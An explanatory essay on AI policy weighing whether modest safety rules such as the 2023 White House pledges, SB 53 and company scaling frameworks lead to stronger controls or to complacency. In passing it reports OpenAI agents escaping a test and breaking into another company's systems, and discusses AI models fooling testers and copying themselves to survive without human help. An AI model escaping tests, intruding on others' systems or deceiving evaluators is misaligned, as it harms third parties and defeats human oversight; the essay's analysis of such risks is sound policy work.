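# Do modest AI safety rules lead to stronger controls or to complacency?

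## The two claims and how to tell which is right

Since 2023 governments have been writing rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and most of the early ones place few demands on the companies that build it. Some are voluntary pledges, and others are laws that require companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. People who want tighter control of AI disagree about whether to welcome such measures. Some think a light first rule makes regulation normal and a stricter rule easier to pass later. Others think it reassures lawmakers and the public without reducing the danger, which makes a stricter rule less likely.

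A modest rule here means a pledge or law that asks for disclosure, reporting or self-chosen safeguards and forbids little. California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 (Stanford Law School, *California's Disclosure Gambit*), is a good example. It requires developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, as the law defines them. The framework must state which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Within those duties, the company largely chooses its own safeguards.

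A stronger control, such as mandatory testing, audits with consequences, licensing or a halt to development, can stop or change what a developer does. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, proposed one in June 2026. As its chief executive Dario Amodei describes it (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*), models trained with more than a set amount of computation would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's own summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds fines tied to worldwide annual revenue, which would rise with repeated violations.

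### How a modest rule might lead to a stronger one

The ratchet effect is the claimed tendency of a first rule to make later, stronger rules more likely and repeal less likely. Part of the claim is that a first rule shifts the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme. Legislators take more of a risk in voting for the first AI safety law than for the next one, because by then the industry has survived under a rule. In the forum essay *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) lists this shift among the possible benefits of weak rules, but only for politicians, since he thinks the public already supports strong regulation.

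A modest rule can also give a government people who know how to regulate AI. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on their ability to regulate later. Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably start too late. Winter and Bullock are not trying to build toward any particular law, and they think sweeping measures such as a treaty against frontier AI development are bad policy. But stronger controls would need the agencies they want to build.

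There is some evidence that governments respond faster when they already have legal powers to use. The forum post *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* compares how long governments took to react to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Italy acted after about 120 days, using powers it already had under European data protection law. The Biden administration's executive order on AI came after 334 days, and the European Union finished its AI Act after 373, having worked on it since 2021. This supports having an authority in place, but it is weaker support for modest rules, because European data protection law gives regulators real powers that a bare disclosure law would not.

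Modest disclosure rules are supposed to lead to stronger controls partly by producing evidence of the risks. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but could not say what form they would take, and that a detailed law written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. The company therefore backed transparency laws, hoping the evidence they produced would later help lawmakers write narrow, well-aimed rules. Dickens describes a similar route. If companies must publish safety tests and the law protects whistleblowers, alarming behaviour by an AI system is more likely to become public, and an alarming enough case might move governments to act. He has less faith in incident reports, since an incident may not occur, may go unnoticed or may come too late.

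Amodei now says the time for stronger controls has come, which looks like a case of modest rules leading to stronger ones. But his main example of what changed is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and he does not credit a filing under any of the transparency laws. He also runs Anthropic, which the new rules would bind and which might gain if its rivals find them harder to meet, so his support is better evidence of Anthropic's position than of how legislatures behave.

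Finally, a first law gives its supporters something to amend. A legislator can add an audit requirement to a law that already has definitions, a list of covered companies and an office that receives the reports. Winter and Bullock observe that regulatory regimes are hard to change and that changing course after an initial commitment can be costly. This supports the part of the ratchet claim that concerns repeal, but it also means that a badly designed first law may be hard to replace with a better one.

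Climate policy offers the best-known parallel. *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, a study of Germany and California, explains how early policies can remove barriers to stricter ones. Dallas Burtraw, one of its co-authors, gives two examples in *Overcoming barriers for climate policy*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). Early support for renewable energy created businesses that lobbied for more climate policy. California's Air Resources Board, founded in the 1960s, built up expertise and trust that later helped the state run its carbon market. The Air Resources Board example applies to AI fairly well, but the renewable energy example applies less well, because subsidies for wind and solar power created an industry that profits from stricter rules, and a duty to publish safety plans creates no comparable industry. Firms that test and audit AI models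 might become one, but only if the law gives them business.

### How a modest rule might breed complacency

The opposing claim begins with false reassurance, in which a weak rule leads people to believe that a danger is under control when it is not. This idea is central to *Against AI Half Measures*, a law review essay on American AI policy by Hartzog, Richards and colleagues. They define a half measure as an action "not forceful or decisive enough" to respond to the risks of AI systems. Such measures tend to be procedural or narrow, or to lack meaningful enforcement. They fail to protect people and can also give the impression that lawmakers have done enough.

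The essay covers four kinds of half measure: transparency, technical improvements such as reducing bias, self-imposed ethical standards, and giving individuals more control over their data. It argues that transparency alone does not give anyone the power to change a system. Disclosure leads to change only if somebody can digest the information and act on it, and if the people exposed have something to lose. A company can also publish so much that the damaging part is hard to find. The essay still considers many disclosure bills worth passing and calls transparency "foundational and stackable", meaning that lawmakers can build on it, but it classes ethics codes and advisory boards without authority as simply ineffective. It also calls for substantive law: duties of loyalty and care toward the people who use or are subject to AI systems, outright bans on the most dangerous designs, and a right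 for individuals to sue.

Safety-washing means using safety language or token measures to gain a reputation for safety without reducing the danger much. Adam Scholl proposed the word in a 2022 forum post, *Safetywashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, although a commenter remembered people in AI ethics using it in 2018. His example is a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which, by the account he cites, spends little on the preserve and many millions on advertising it. A later post, *Beware safety-washing* (2023), describes how an AI company might choose whichever idea of safety suits its business, or feature a safety team in the press while giving it little power. Among the harms it lists are false security and a weaker incentive for companies to pay for real safety measures once they have a reputation for safety.

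A modest rule could make this easier. A firm that has signed a pledge or filed the required document can point to a government's approval as well as its own advertising. But a published plan, unlike an advertisement, gives critics a text they can hold the company to. Dickens thinks the plans are a small gain at best. Most frontier companies already publish them, he considers them far too weak to prevent human extinction, and he expects companies to drop them when they become inconvenient. He adds that a legal duty to follow its own plan may tempt a company to write one that commits it to nothing.

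Forestalling happens when a weak measure removes the political demand for a stronger one. Dickens calls a version of this regulation fatigue, in which lawmakers with some rules in place may ask why they need more. Hartzog and colleagues say that ethical principles can delay law by giving an illusion of progress, and they see the same problem in the many bills that set up a committee to study AI. Their example is a task force on automated decisions that New York City created in 2017 without real authority to demand information from city agencies and contractors. As an exception, they cite a Connecticut working group that helped produce a substantial bill on high-risk AI systems. The bill passed the state Senate in 2024 but then died under threat of a veto.

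A weak law can also legitimise the thing it regulates. Hartzog and colleagues argue that when Maryland limited police use of facial recognition, it also accepted that the police would use the technology, without addressing whether they should have it at all. The equivalent for frontier AI would be a law on how companies must document a dangerous model, passed by a legislature that never debated whether anyone should build it.

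Reformers have limited time, so working on a weak bill leaves less of it for a strong one. Dickens thinks this is probably not worth it, because weak rules are unlikely to prevent extinction and there may not be much time left. He makes a sensible exception for support that takes little effort. A group that mostly campaigns for strong measures loses little by endorsing SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, another disclosure law, since neither was competing with a stronger bill.

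None of this evidence measures the effect of modest rules. Hartzog and colleagues base much of their case on about thirty years of American privacy law, in which notices and consent forms multiplied while, in their view, exploitation of personal data continued. That precedent is serious, but it doesn't show whether the United States would have passed a stronger privacy law if it had never tried the weak approach, and the complacency claim depends on that comparison. Hartzog made the argument in *We Need Stronger Safeguards from Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, before the state laws on frontier AI existed, so we can at least use those laws to test it.

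### Why the answer turns on how hard alignment is

Alignment means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. If it proves easy, companies may mostly achieve it for commercial reasons, and a rule that makes them record their tests and report their accidents may be enough to catch the careless ones. If it proves hard, a company can fully follow its published plan and still release a system that nobody can control. In that case disclosure does little directly, and the rule's value depends mainly on whether it makes stronger controls more or less likely.

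The calculation below uses only invented numbers to illustrate the difference between the two claims. Suppose the chance of a strong law is 20% without a modest rule. The modest rule raises it to 25% if the ratchet claim is right, or lowers it to 15% if the complacency claim is right. The first three rows below give the assumed risk of a catastrophe.

| Invented figures | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
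|---|---|---|
| Risk with no rule | 2% | 50% |
| Risk with the modest rule alone | 1% | 49% |
| Risk under a strong law | 0.5% | 20% |
| Overall risk without the modest rule (strong law 20% likely) | 1.70% | 44.00% |
| Overall risk with it, strong law 25% likely | 0.88% | 41.75% |
| Overall risk with it, strong law 15% likely | 0.93% | 44.65% |

Each overall figure is a weighted average. For instance, in the hard world without the modest rule, the risk has a 20% chance of being 20% and an 80% chance of being 50%, so the overall risk is 44%.

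In the easy world, the modest rule cuts the risk roughly in half, and it barely matters which claim is right. But in the hard world, the rule lowers the risk by 2.25 percentage points if it makes a strong law more likely, and raises it by 0.65 points if it makes one less likely.

The general form is short. Let *p* be the chance of a strong law without the modest rule and *d* the change the modest rule makes to that chance. Let *r*₀ be the risk with no rule, *r*₁ the risk with the modest rule alone and *s* the risk under a strong law. Then

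change in risk = −(1 − *p*)(*r*₀ − *r*₁) − *d*(*r*₁ − *s*).

The first term is the good the modest rule does directly in cases where no strong law would have passed. The second is its political effect, which grows with the gap between what a modest rule and a strong law can achieve. With the hard-world numbers, the modest rule does net harm if it lowers the chance of a strong law by more than about 2.8 percentage points. It could eliminate that chance and still do net good with the easy-world numbers.

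People who disagree about modest rules may disagree about one of these inputs. Someone who doubts that strong laws work will put *s* close to *r*₁. Winter and Bullock, for example, are unsure that restricting AI in democracies would lower the long-run danger, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research. If a strong law in the hard world cut the risk only to 45%, the modest rule would be worth having even if the complacency claim were right. Hartzog and colleagues base their case on surveillance, manipulation and discrimination rather than alignment, and regard the debate about extinction as a red herring. The same arithmetic still applies to those harms if disclosure does little to reduce them and substantive law would do a lot.

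Dickens assumes something close to the hard world. He wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, and he expects tests to miss the worst dangers because a system that could kill everyone could also fool its testers. He is still glad when weak rules pass, partly because a ban would need some of the same mechanisms, such as a way to know who can build advanced AI. But he thinks strong rules are a lot better and would rather put his own effort there.

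He found the evidence inconclusive on whether weak rules lead to strong ones. He could think of cases in which strong regulation followed weak regulation and cases in which it did not. The most rigorous research he knew of was a 1983 review of experiments on whether a small request makes people more willing to agree to a large one, and its results were mixed. He calls his own arguments far from definitive. The same is true of the arguments in the general debate, which is a reason to look at what particular rules have led to.

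### Four questions to ask of each rule

*Was the next rule stronger or weaker?* A rule's length and ambition are poor guides to its strength. A second law is still modest if it only doubles the number of documents a company must publish, while a single clause that lets an official stop a release is a stronger control. Repeals and delays are also evidence, since the ratchet claim predicts fewer of them.

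The order of events does not show that one rule caused the next, so it helps to know whether the people who cited the first rule at the time wanted more rules or no more. Amodei wanted more. In his essay, he names the transparency laws as an earlier stage and, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported, calls them insufficient. A lobbyist who tells a committee that existing law already covers the problem is citing the first rule to argue against another. Such statements should be discounted somewhat, because opponents of regulation would have found another argument if the first law had not existed. A citation matters most when it comes from somebody whose vote was in doubt.

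*What alternative was available?* A modest law can crowd out a better one only if the better one could have passed, which critics often assume. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, defended the RAISE Act while it was still a bill in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025). He was answering critics who accepted the need for a law on catastrophic risk but opposed each actual bill as vague or badly enforced. He argued that rejecting a bill in favour of a better one makes sense only if the critic can describe the better law and has reason to think a legislature will offer it. Otherwise the likely result is a worse law or none. The same test applies to critics who find a bill too weak. Winter and Bullock judged in April 2026 that neither a treaty against frontier development nor a moratorium on data centres had a realistic chance in the near future. If they were right, a disclosure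 law passed around then did not prevent a treaty, though it may have prevented an audit requirement or a bigger fine.

*Could something else, such as an accident, explain what came next?* In most industries, according to *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, effective regulation follows a disaster, but AI rules have multiplied without a comparable disaster. In the paper's hand-coded list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025, the rate rose from 0.15 events per month before ChatGPT's release to one per month after it. Statistical tests could not establish whether public attention led to the rules or whether attention, news coverage, AI capabilities and law were all rising together. Dickens raises the same problem: a weak rule and the strong rule that follows it may both come from a change in public attitudes. Even if an accident prompted the strong rule, the weak one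 may have contributed. A reporting duty may be the reason anyone heard about the accident, and an existing statute may be the reason lawmakers could respond within months. Evidence of this would include an incident report that lawmakers relied on or a section of the old law that they rewrote.

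## The voluntary pledges of 2023 in Washington and London

In 2023 the American and British governments each persuaded the leading AI companies to make safety promises that neither government could enforce. The American government issued a binding order about three months later, but the next president revoked it. The British government elected in 2024 promised to impose legal obligations on the companies but had not done so by December 2026.

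### What the companies promised the White House

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the White House announcement, lists eight. The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks with governments and each other. They would guard their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model, and help outsiders report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish what their systems can and cannot do, study social harms such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

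*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the July 2023 pledges applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They therefore left out every model already on sale. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, under a text that covered any model more powerful than the signer's own current best, and Apple joined in July 2024. Neither text set penalties or defined what would count as keeping a promise.

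Officials presented the commitments as a step toward law. When the administration announced them in July, it promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation, and a White House official briefing reporters made the same connection, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. The White House's September fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called them "an important bridge to government action". The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. These statements made it harder to use the pledges to argue that no law was necessary.

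Critics doubted that the promises meant much. The Associated Press reported in Claims Journal (2023) that some of them called for outside oversight without settling who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. TechRadar wrote in the headline of *AI companies voluntarily commit to better safety and transparency* that the companies "can ignore pledges if they want". Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer said he would build on the pledges with legislation. Senator Mark Warner called them a step in the right direction but said the country also needed some regulation. Both were Democrats who already wanted an AI law, so their reactions show that the pledges did not satisfy them, but are little evidence of how undecided legislators responded.

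Within two months, two senators proposed stronger rules. In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license the developers of the most advanced models. Congress had not enacted it, or any other law on frontier AI safety, by the time Biden left office.

### The executive order and its revocation

Biden signed the promised executive order on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but a few provisions bound companies directly. Biden based these on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president some power over industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and how the model performed in safety tests. The threshold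 was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

The order turned parts of two July promises, on testing and on the security of model weights, into legal duties to report. It did not require companies to meet a security standard or models to pass a test. A company could report an alarming result to the government and release the model anyway. The order was therefore a modest rule, though a binding one. By outside estimates, no model on the market in October 2023 had reached the general threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

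The administration announced that it was drafting the order in the same document that announced the pledges, so both were parts of one plan and the order should not count as an early success for the ratchet. The sequence does show that the pledges did not stop an administration that already meant to go further. They may also have made the order easier to write and harder for the companies to oppose, since the companies would be reporting on tests they had just promised to run.

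Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal, which did not need a vote in Congress. The reporting duties had lasted less than fifteen months. The administration kept the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to test models, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The voluntary commitments also survived, as Wang and colleagues note. They were not binding, so perhaps nobody saw a reason to repeal them.

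### How well the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues did the most thorough check of the July pledges. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 signers on each one. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

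The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Inflection was the exception among the early signers, at about 37%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
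| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Testing before release | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% or 17% |

Wang and colleagues give the score for model weights as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The figures differ because Palantir gets zero in the first and full marks in the second. The model weights score is the lowest either way, and at least ten companies got zero. The score for marking content is high partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and mostly passed by default. The eight that made them still averaged 84%.

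Companies did best where a promise matched their commercial interest. All 16 published what their models could do, which is also how they market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk the pledge named, and only those two showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

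These scores measure disclosure, and a company may have kept a promise without publishing the proof. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed anything, because nobody knows what the same companies would have done without signing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signers scored higher because their existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the companies would have done much of what earned that 69% without the pledges.

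The findings give some support to the worry about false reassurance. More than a year after most of the companies signed, researchers who read hundreds of documents could not establish whether many of the promises had been kept, and some promises were too vague to judge. A company that pledges to "protect children" can cite almost anything as evidence that it has done so. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action, and they recommend that future pledges name specific goals and come with progress reports. But they did not study whether the pledges reassured voters or legislators.

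### Bletchley and the British bill that never came

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. He had said in a speech the week before that Britain would not rush to regulate, because it was hard to write sensible laws for something people did not yet fully understand. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for a shared scientific understanding of the risks and more openness from frontier developers.

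On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, including all seven July signers, agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. The agreement was voluntary and did not oblige a company to hold back a model that tested badly. Britain assigned its part of the work to a new AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

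The Labour Party then won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That month's King's Speech, which set out the new government's legislative plans, repeated the aim without naming a bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Such a law would have been a very direct example of a ratchet. In 2025, however, the *Guardian* reported that ministers had put off the bill, at first partly to stay in step with the Trump administration and later to prepare a broader one that would also deal with copyright.

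In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, reported that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the AI Security Institute's work but stresses that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a danger. The ten gaps the committee lists include the lack of any legal power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or halt a deployment.

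On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. His main argument was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, nearly all of which come from abroad. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created, according to a *Guardian* report that Constantin cites.

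That fear suggests that a voluntary measure could block a stronger one without making anybody complacent. The institute sees unreleased models because companies let it, so the government could lose that access if it offends them. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government had already spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep the access (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The committee looked at the same dependence on voluntary access and concluded that Britain needed legal powers. Its chair, Liam Byrne, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

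Reynolds spoke after months of pressure in the other direction. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an AI safety law and an oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The same month the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan about OpenAI agents that had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. She asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*). In a letter to Byrne later that month, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

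Some new powers may still come through a different bill. In October the government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to deal with AI risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) included the idea of a system for reporting near misses. The government then tabled a clause that would give it wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). If Smith is right and the clause passes, Britain could have a legal basis for mandatory testing without passing the promised AI bill. Reynolds's remarks in December make it doubtful that ministers would use such a power soon.

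### Whether the pledges delayed law

The United States followed its voluntary pledges with a stronger rule, but later revoked it. Britain still had no stronger rule on frontier models in force three years after the Bletchley summit. Neither country's record looks much like a steady progression from modest rules to stronger controls.

The American pledges probably did not keep Congress from passing a law. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives from January 2023, and Congress passed nothing on frontier safety even though the Senate's leader wanted legislation and a licensing plan had a sponsor from each party. The politicians who cited the pledges most prominently wanted to build on them. Biden could demand reports under the Defense Production Act, but a licensing system would almost certainly have needed Congress. Without the pledges, there would realistically have been nothing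 in place from July 2023 until Biden's executive order three months later.

Britain is the better example for the complacency side because its government could have passed a law. Labour had a large majority and a manifesto promise, and by November 2024 a minister was describing what the bill would do. The voluntary arrangement then became part of the argument against legislating, though it is hard to say how large a part. Ministers also worried about relations with Washington and about British users losing the newest models, and they would have had both worries without the Bletchley summit. I suspect these worries mattered more than the institute's access, but nobody outside the government can check.

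Other events explain much of what did change. ChatGPT had put AI on every government's agenda before any company signed a pledge, and an election determined what happened to the American order. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November 2026 that Britain needed "a new conversation about AI", he pointed to a jump in AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which he also reads from a letter by the AI Security Institute, warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He credited Sunak with founding the institute. This is decent evidence that a modest measure can build expertise that later influences a government. But Burnham offered four principles for international talks, including independent checks on developers, and six days later Reynolds ruled out the domestic law.

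The American executive order did not work as a ratchet toward stronger controls, because one election put its opponents in office and they revoked it on their first day. But executive orders are easy to reverse, since a president can revoke one with a signature, while repealing a federal statute takes both chambers of Congress. The American and British testing institutes lasted longer, and both survived a change of governing party, though under new names.

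Narayan has offered a more hopeful precedent. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech he gave in October, he recalled that Britain's early laws on child labour achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed four factory inspectors for thousands of mills, which he called "a modest beginning". But the 1833 Act also banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, and the inspectors had the power to enter mills and enforce the law. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, but so far it has to ask for access.

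## Company safety frameworks, written into law and then weakened

The testing agreements of 2023 left open what a company should do if a test found something dangerous. Safety frameworks were meant to settle that in advance. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and its main rivals followed. By 2026, rules in California and the European Union required frontier developers to have one. By then Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind, and other companies had loosened promises of their own.

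### How a framework leads from a test to a pause

Anthropic (2023) called its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and for a while people used that name for any such plan. The policy sorts AI models into safety levels, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but could not yet cause a catastrophe. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

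A model would reach level 3 if it made deliberate mass harm substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

Anthropic promised to test for these abilities every three months and each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute measures the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The tests were meant to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For example, if danger begins at 600 units, the warning should come at 100. If a test at 99 units finds nothing, the next must take place by 396 units, which is still below 600. This margin only works if the company can estimate how far a warning is from the danger, and Anthropic later admitted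 that it could not do this with confidence.

Anthropic's response to a warning depended on whether the level 3 safeguards were ready. If they were, it would switch them on and continue training. If not, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model turned out to be well short of danger, training could resume once the company had written better tests. If the model was close to level 3, training had to wait for the safeguards. If it had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

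Some safeguards had to be in place before training could continue. Security had to be good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights, and even a state would have to spend heavily to do so. Other safeguards had to be in place before anyone, including Anthropic's own staff, could use the model. These had to prevent leading experts from getting seriously dangerous help from it, even after dozens of hours of trying on each subject.

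This was a real stopping rule, and Anthropic said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But no outsider could enforce the rule, and the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic had set up to help oversee the company. The policy also allowed a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward catastrophe. For ordinary competition, a footnote barred Anthropic from using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for releasing one.

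### The argument of October 2023

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, presented it in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) as a step toward law. In his scenario, companies promise to stop at certain capabilities. Governments then see the system working and turn it into binding regulation. Later, governments require developers to show that they understand a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception, and a company that cannot show this stays blocked.

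He expected this for three reasons. Governments are good at dealing with a few reckless companies once most of an industry has accepted a standard. Political influence tends to grow with each success, so an early win would help advocates get the next one. And companies give up possible future profits more readily than present ones, so they more easily accept strict conditions on models they have not built yet. If he was right, frameworks should have spread first and then become mandatory, with their stopping rules intact or stronger.

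Paul Christiano had developed the idea with ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he guessed that a very good framework, properly carried out, might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold. He did not think voluntary frameworks could replace regulation, because some companies would not adopt them and nobody would oversee them properly. But he expected them to make effective regulation more likely by showing governments what companies already did and building the experience regulators would need. He said he would have had serious reservations about the frameworks if he had expected them to make such regulation less likely.

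Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a worldwide pause in principle but doubted that a coalition for one existed. In *We're not ready* (2023) he argued that people who disagreed about the size of the danger could still agree on conditions under which companies should stop. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. He also raised the main objection, that governments might decide not to regulate, or might copy the companies' policies into law and go no further. He thought this risk was fairly low. If voters wanted more than companies offered, the frameworks would serve as a minimum. If voters did not, the industry would at least have accepted some conditions for pausing, although this benefit depended on companies keeping those conditions.

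Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards and had studied nuclear safety rules, expected the frameworks to do harm by default. In *Responsible Scaling Policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), he complained that the frameworks gave no probabilities. Anthropic called it "unlikely" that a level 3 model could survive on its own outside the company, but that could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand, and only the smaller risk might be tolerable. Nuclear regulators state an acceptable accident rate and make operators show that they meet it.

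Campos also objected to what he called the white knight clause, which lets a company go ahead with a dangerous system because a worse company might otherwise build one first. He thought the clause in effect cancelled the commitment, since every company considers itself the good one. He predicted that companies would urge governments to adopt a weak version of the frameworks, and that policymakers would probably accept it because it seemed to offer safety without slowing anything down. He wanted companies to rename the frameworks "voluntary safety commitments" and say openly that governments should not adopt them as policy.

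The two sides agreed on more than the titles of their posts suggest. A commenter who defended the frameworks against Campos accepted that the existing ones were insufficient, but thought that putting them into law would make better rules easier to pass later. The commenter inferred that Campos expected AI to advance too fast for anyone to revise the first law, and Campos had written that there was very little time to update regulations. Hubinger wrote in the discussion of his post that he shared the worry that a framework might look adequate to governments without being adequate.

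### From Seoul to the statute book

The practice spread quickly. OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, defining what levels of risk it considered intolerable and explaining how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce the risk enough.

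About a dozen companies had published frameworks by March 2025. Meta published its first a week before the Paris summit, which suggests the deadline had some effect. The companies also borrowed from each other. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) credits Anthropic with the idea of separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, and Meta with part of its method for choosing which risks to track.

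Governments then began to require these frameworks. In a February review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) listed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice as rules that require developers to write and publish them. It counted the rules as a success for its policy, saying the policy's principles had helped to inform early AI rules. Anthropic had an interest in taking credit, but its claim is plausible because the rules require a document much like the one it invented in 2023.

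Hubinger was right that governments would build on what companies were already doing, and it happened within three years. But the binding regulation he described would have stopped a company from training a more dangerous model until it had passed a test. These rules largely let the company decide where the threshold lies and what to do when a model reaches it, which is close to the outcome Karnofsky had worried about. Campos was also partly right, although the fact that legislators adopted a weak version does not prove that the companies misled anybody. Legislators may have known it was weak and passed what they could.

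### The promises that companies took back

Anthropic's policy became less specific in stages. The changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records most of the changes below. OpenAI made its main revision in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) compared the new text with the old.

| Company and date | Earlier promise | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Test every three months, with a sixfold safety margin | Test every six months, with no fixed margin |
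| Anthropic, March 2025 | Define the tests for level 4 before training a level 3 model | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release no model above "medium" risk | Release a "high" risk model if safeguards reduce the danger enough |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Treat persuasion as one of the dangers to test for | Deal with persuasion through terms of service and monitoring |
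| Anthropic, May 2025 | Protect weights against insiders, except the most sophisticated ones working for a state | Exclude all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause whenever the required safeguards are not ready | Delay in a few defined situations, and otherwise at its own discretion |

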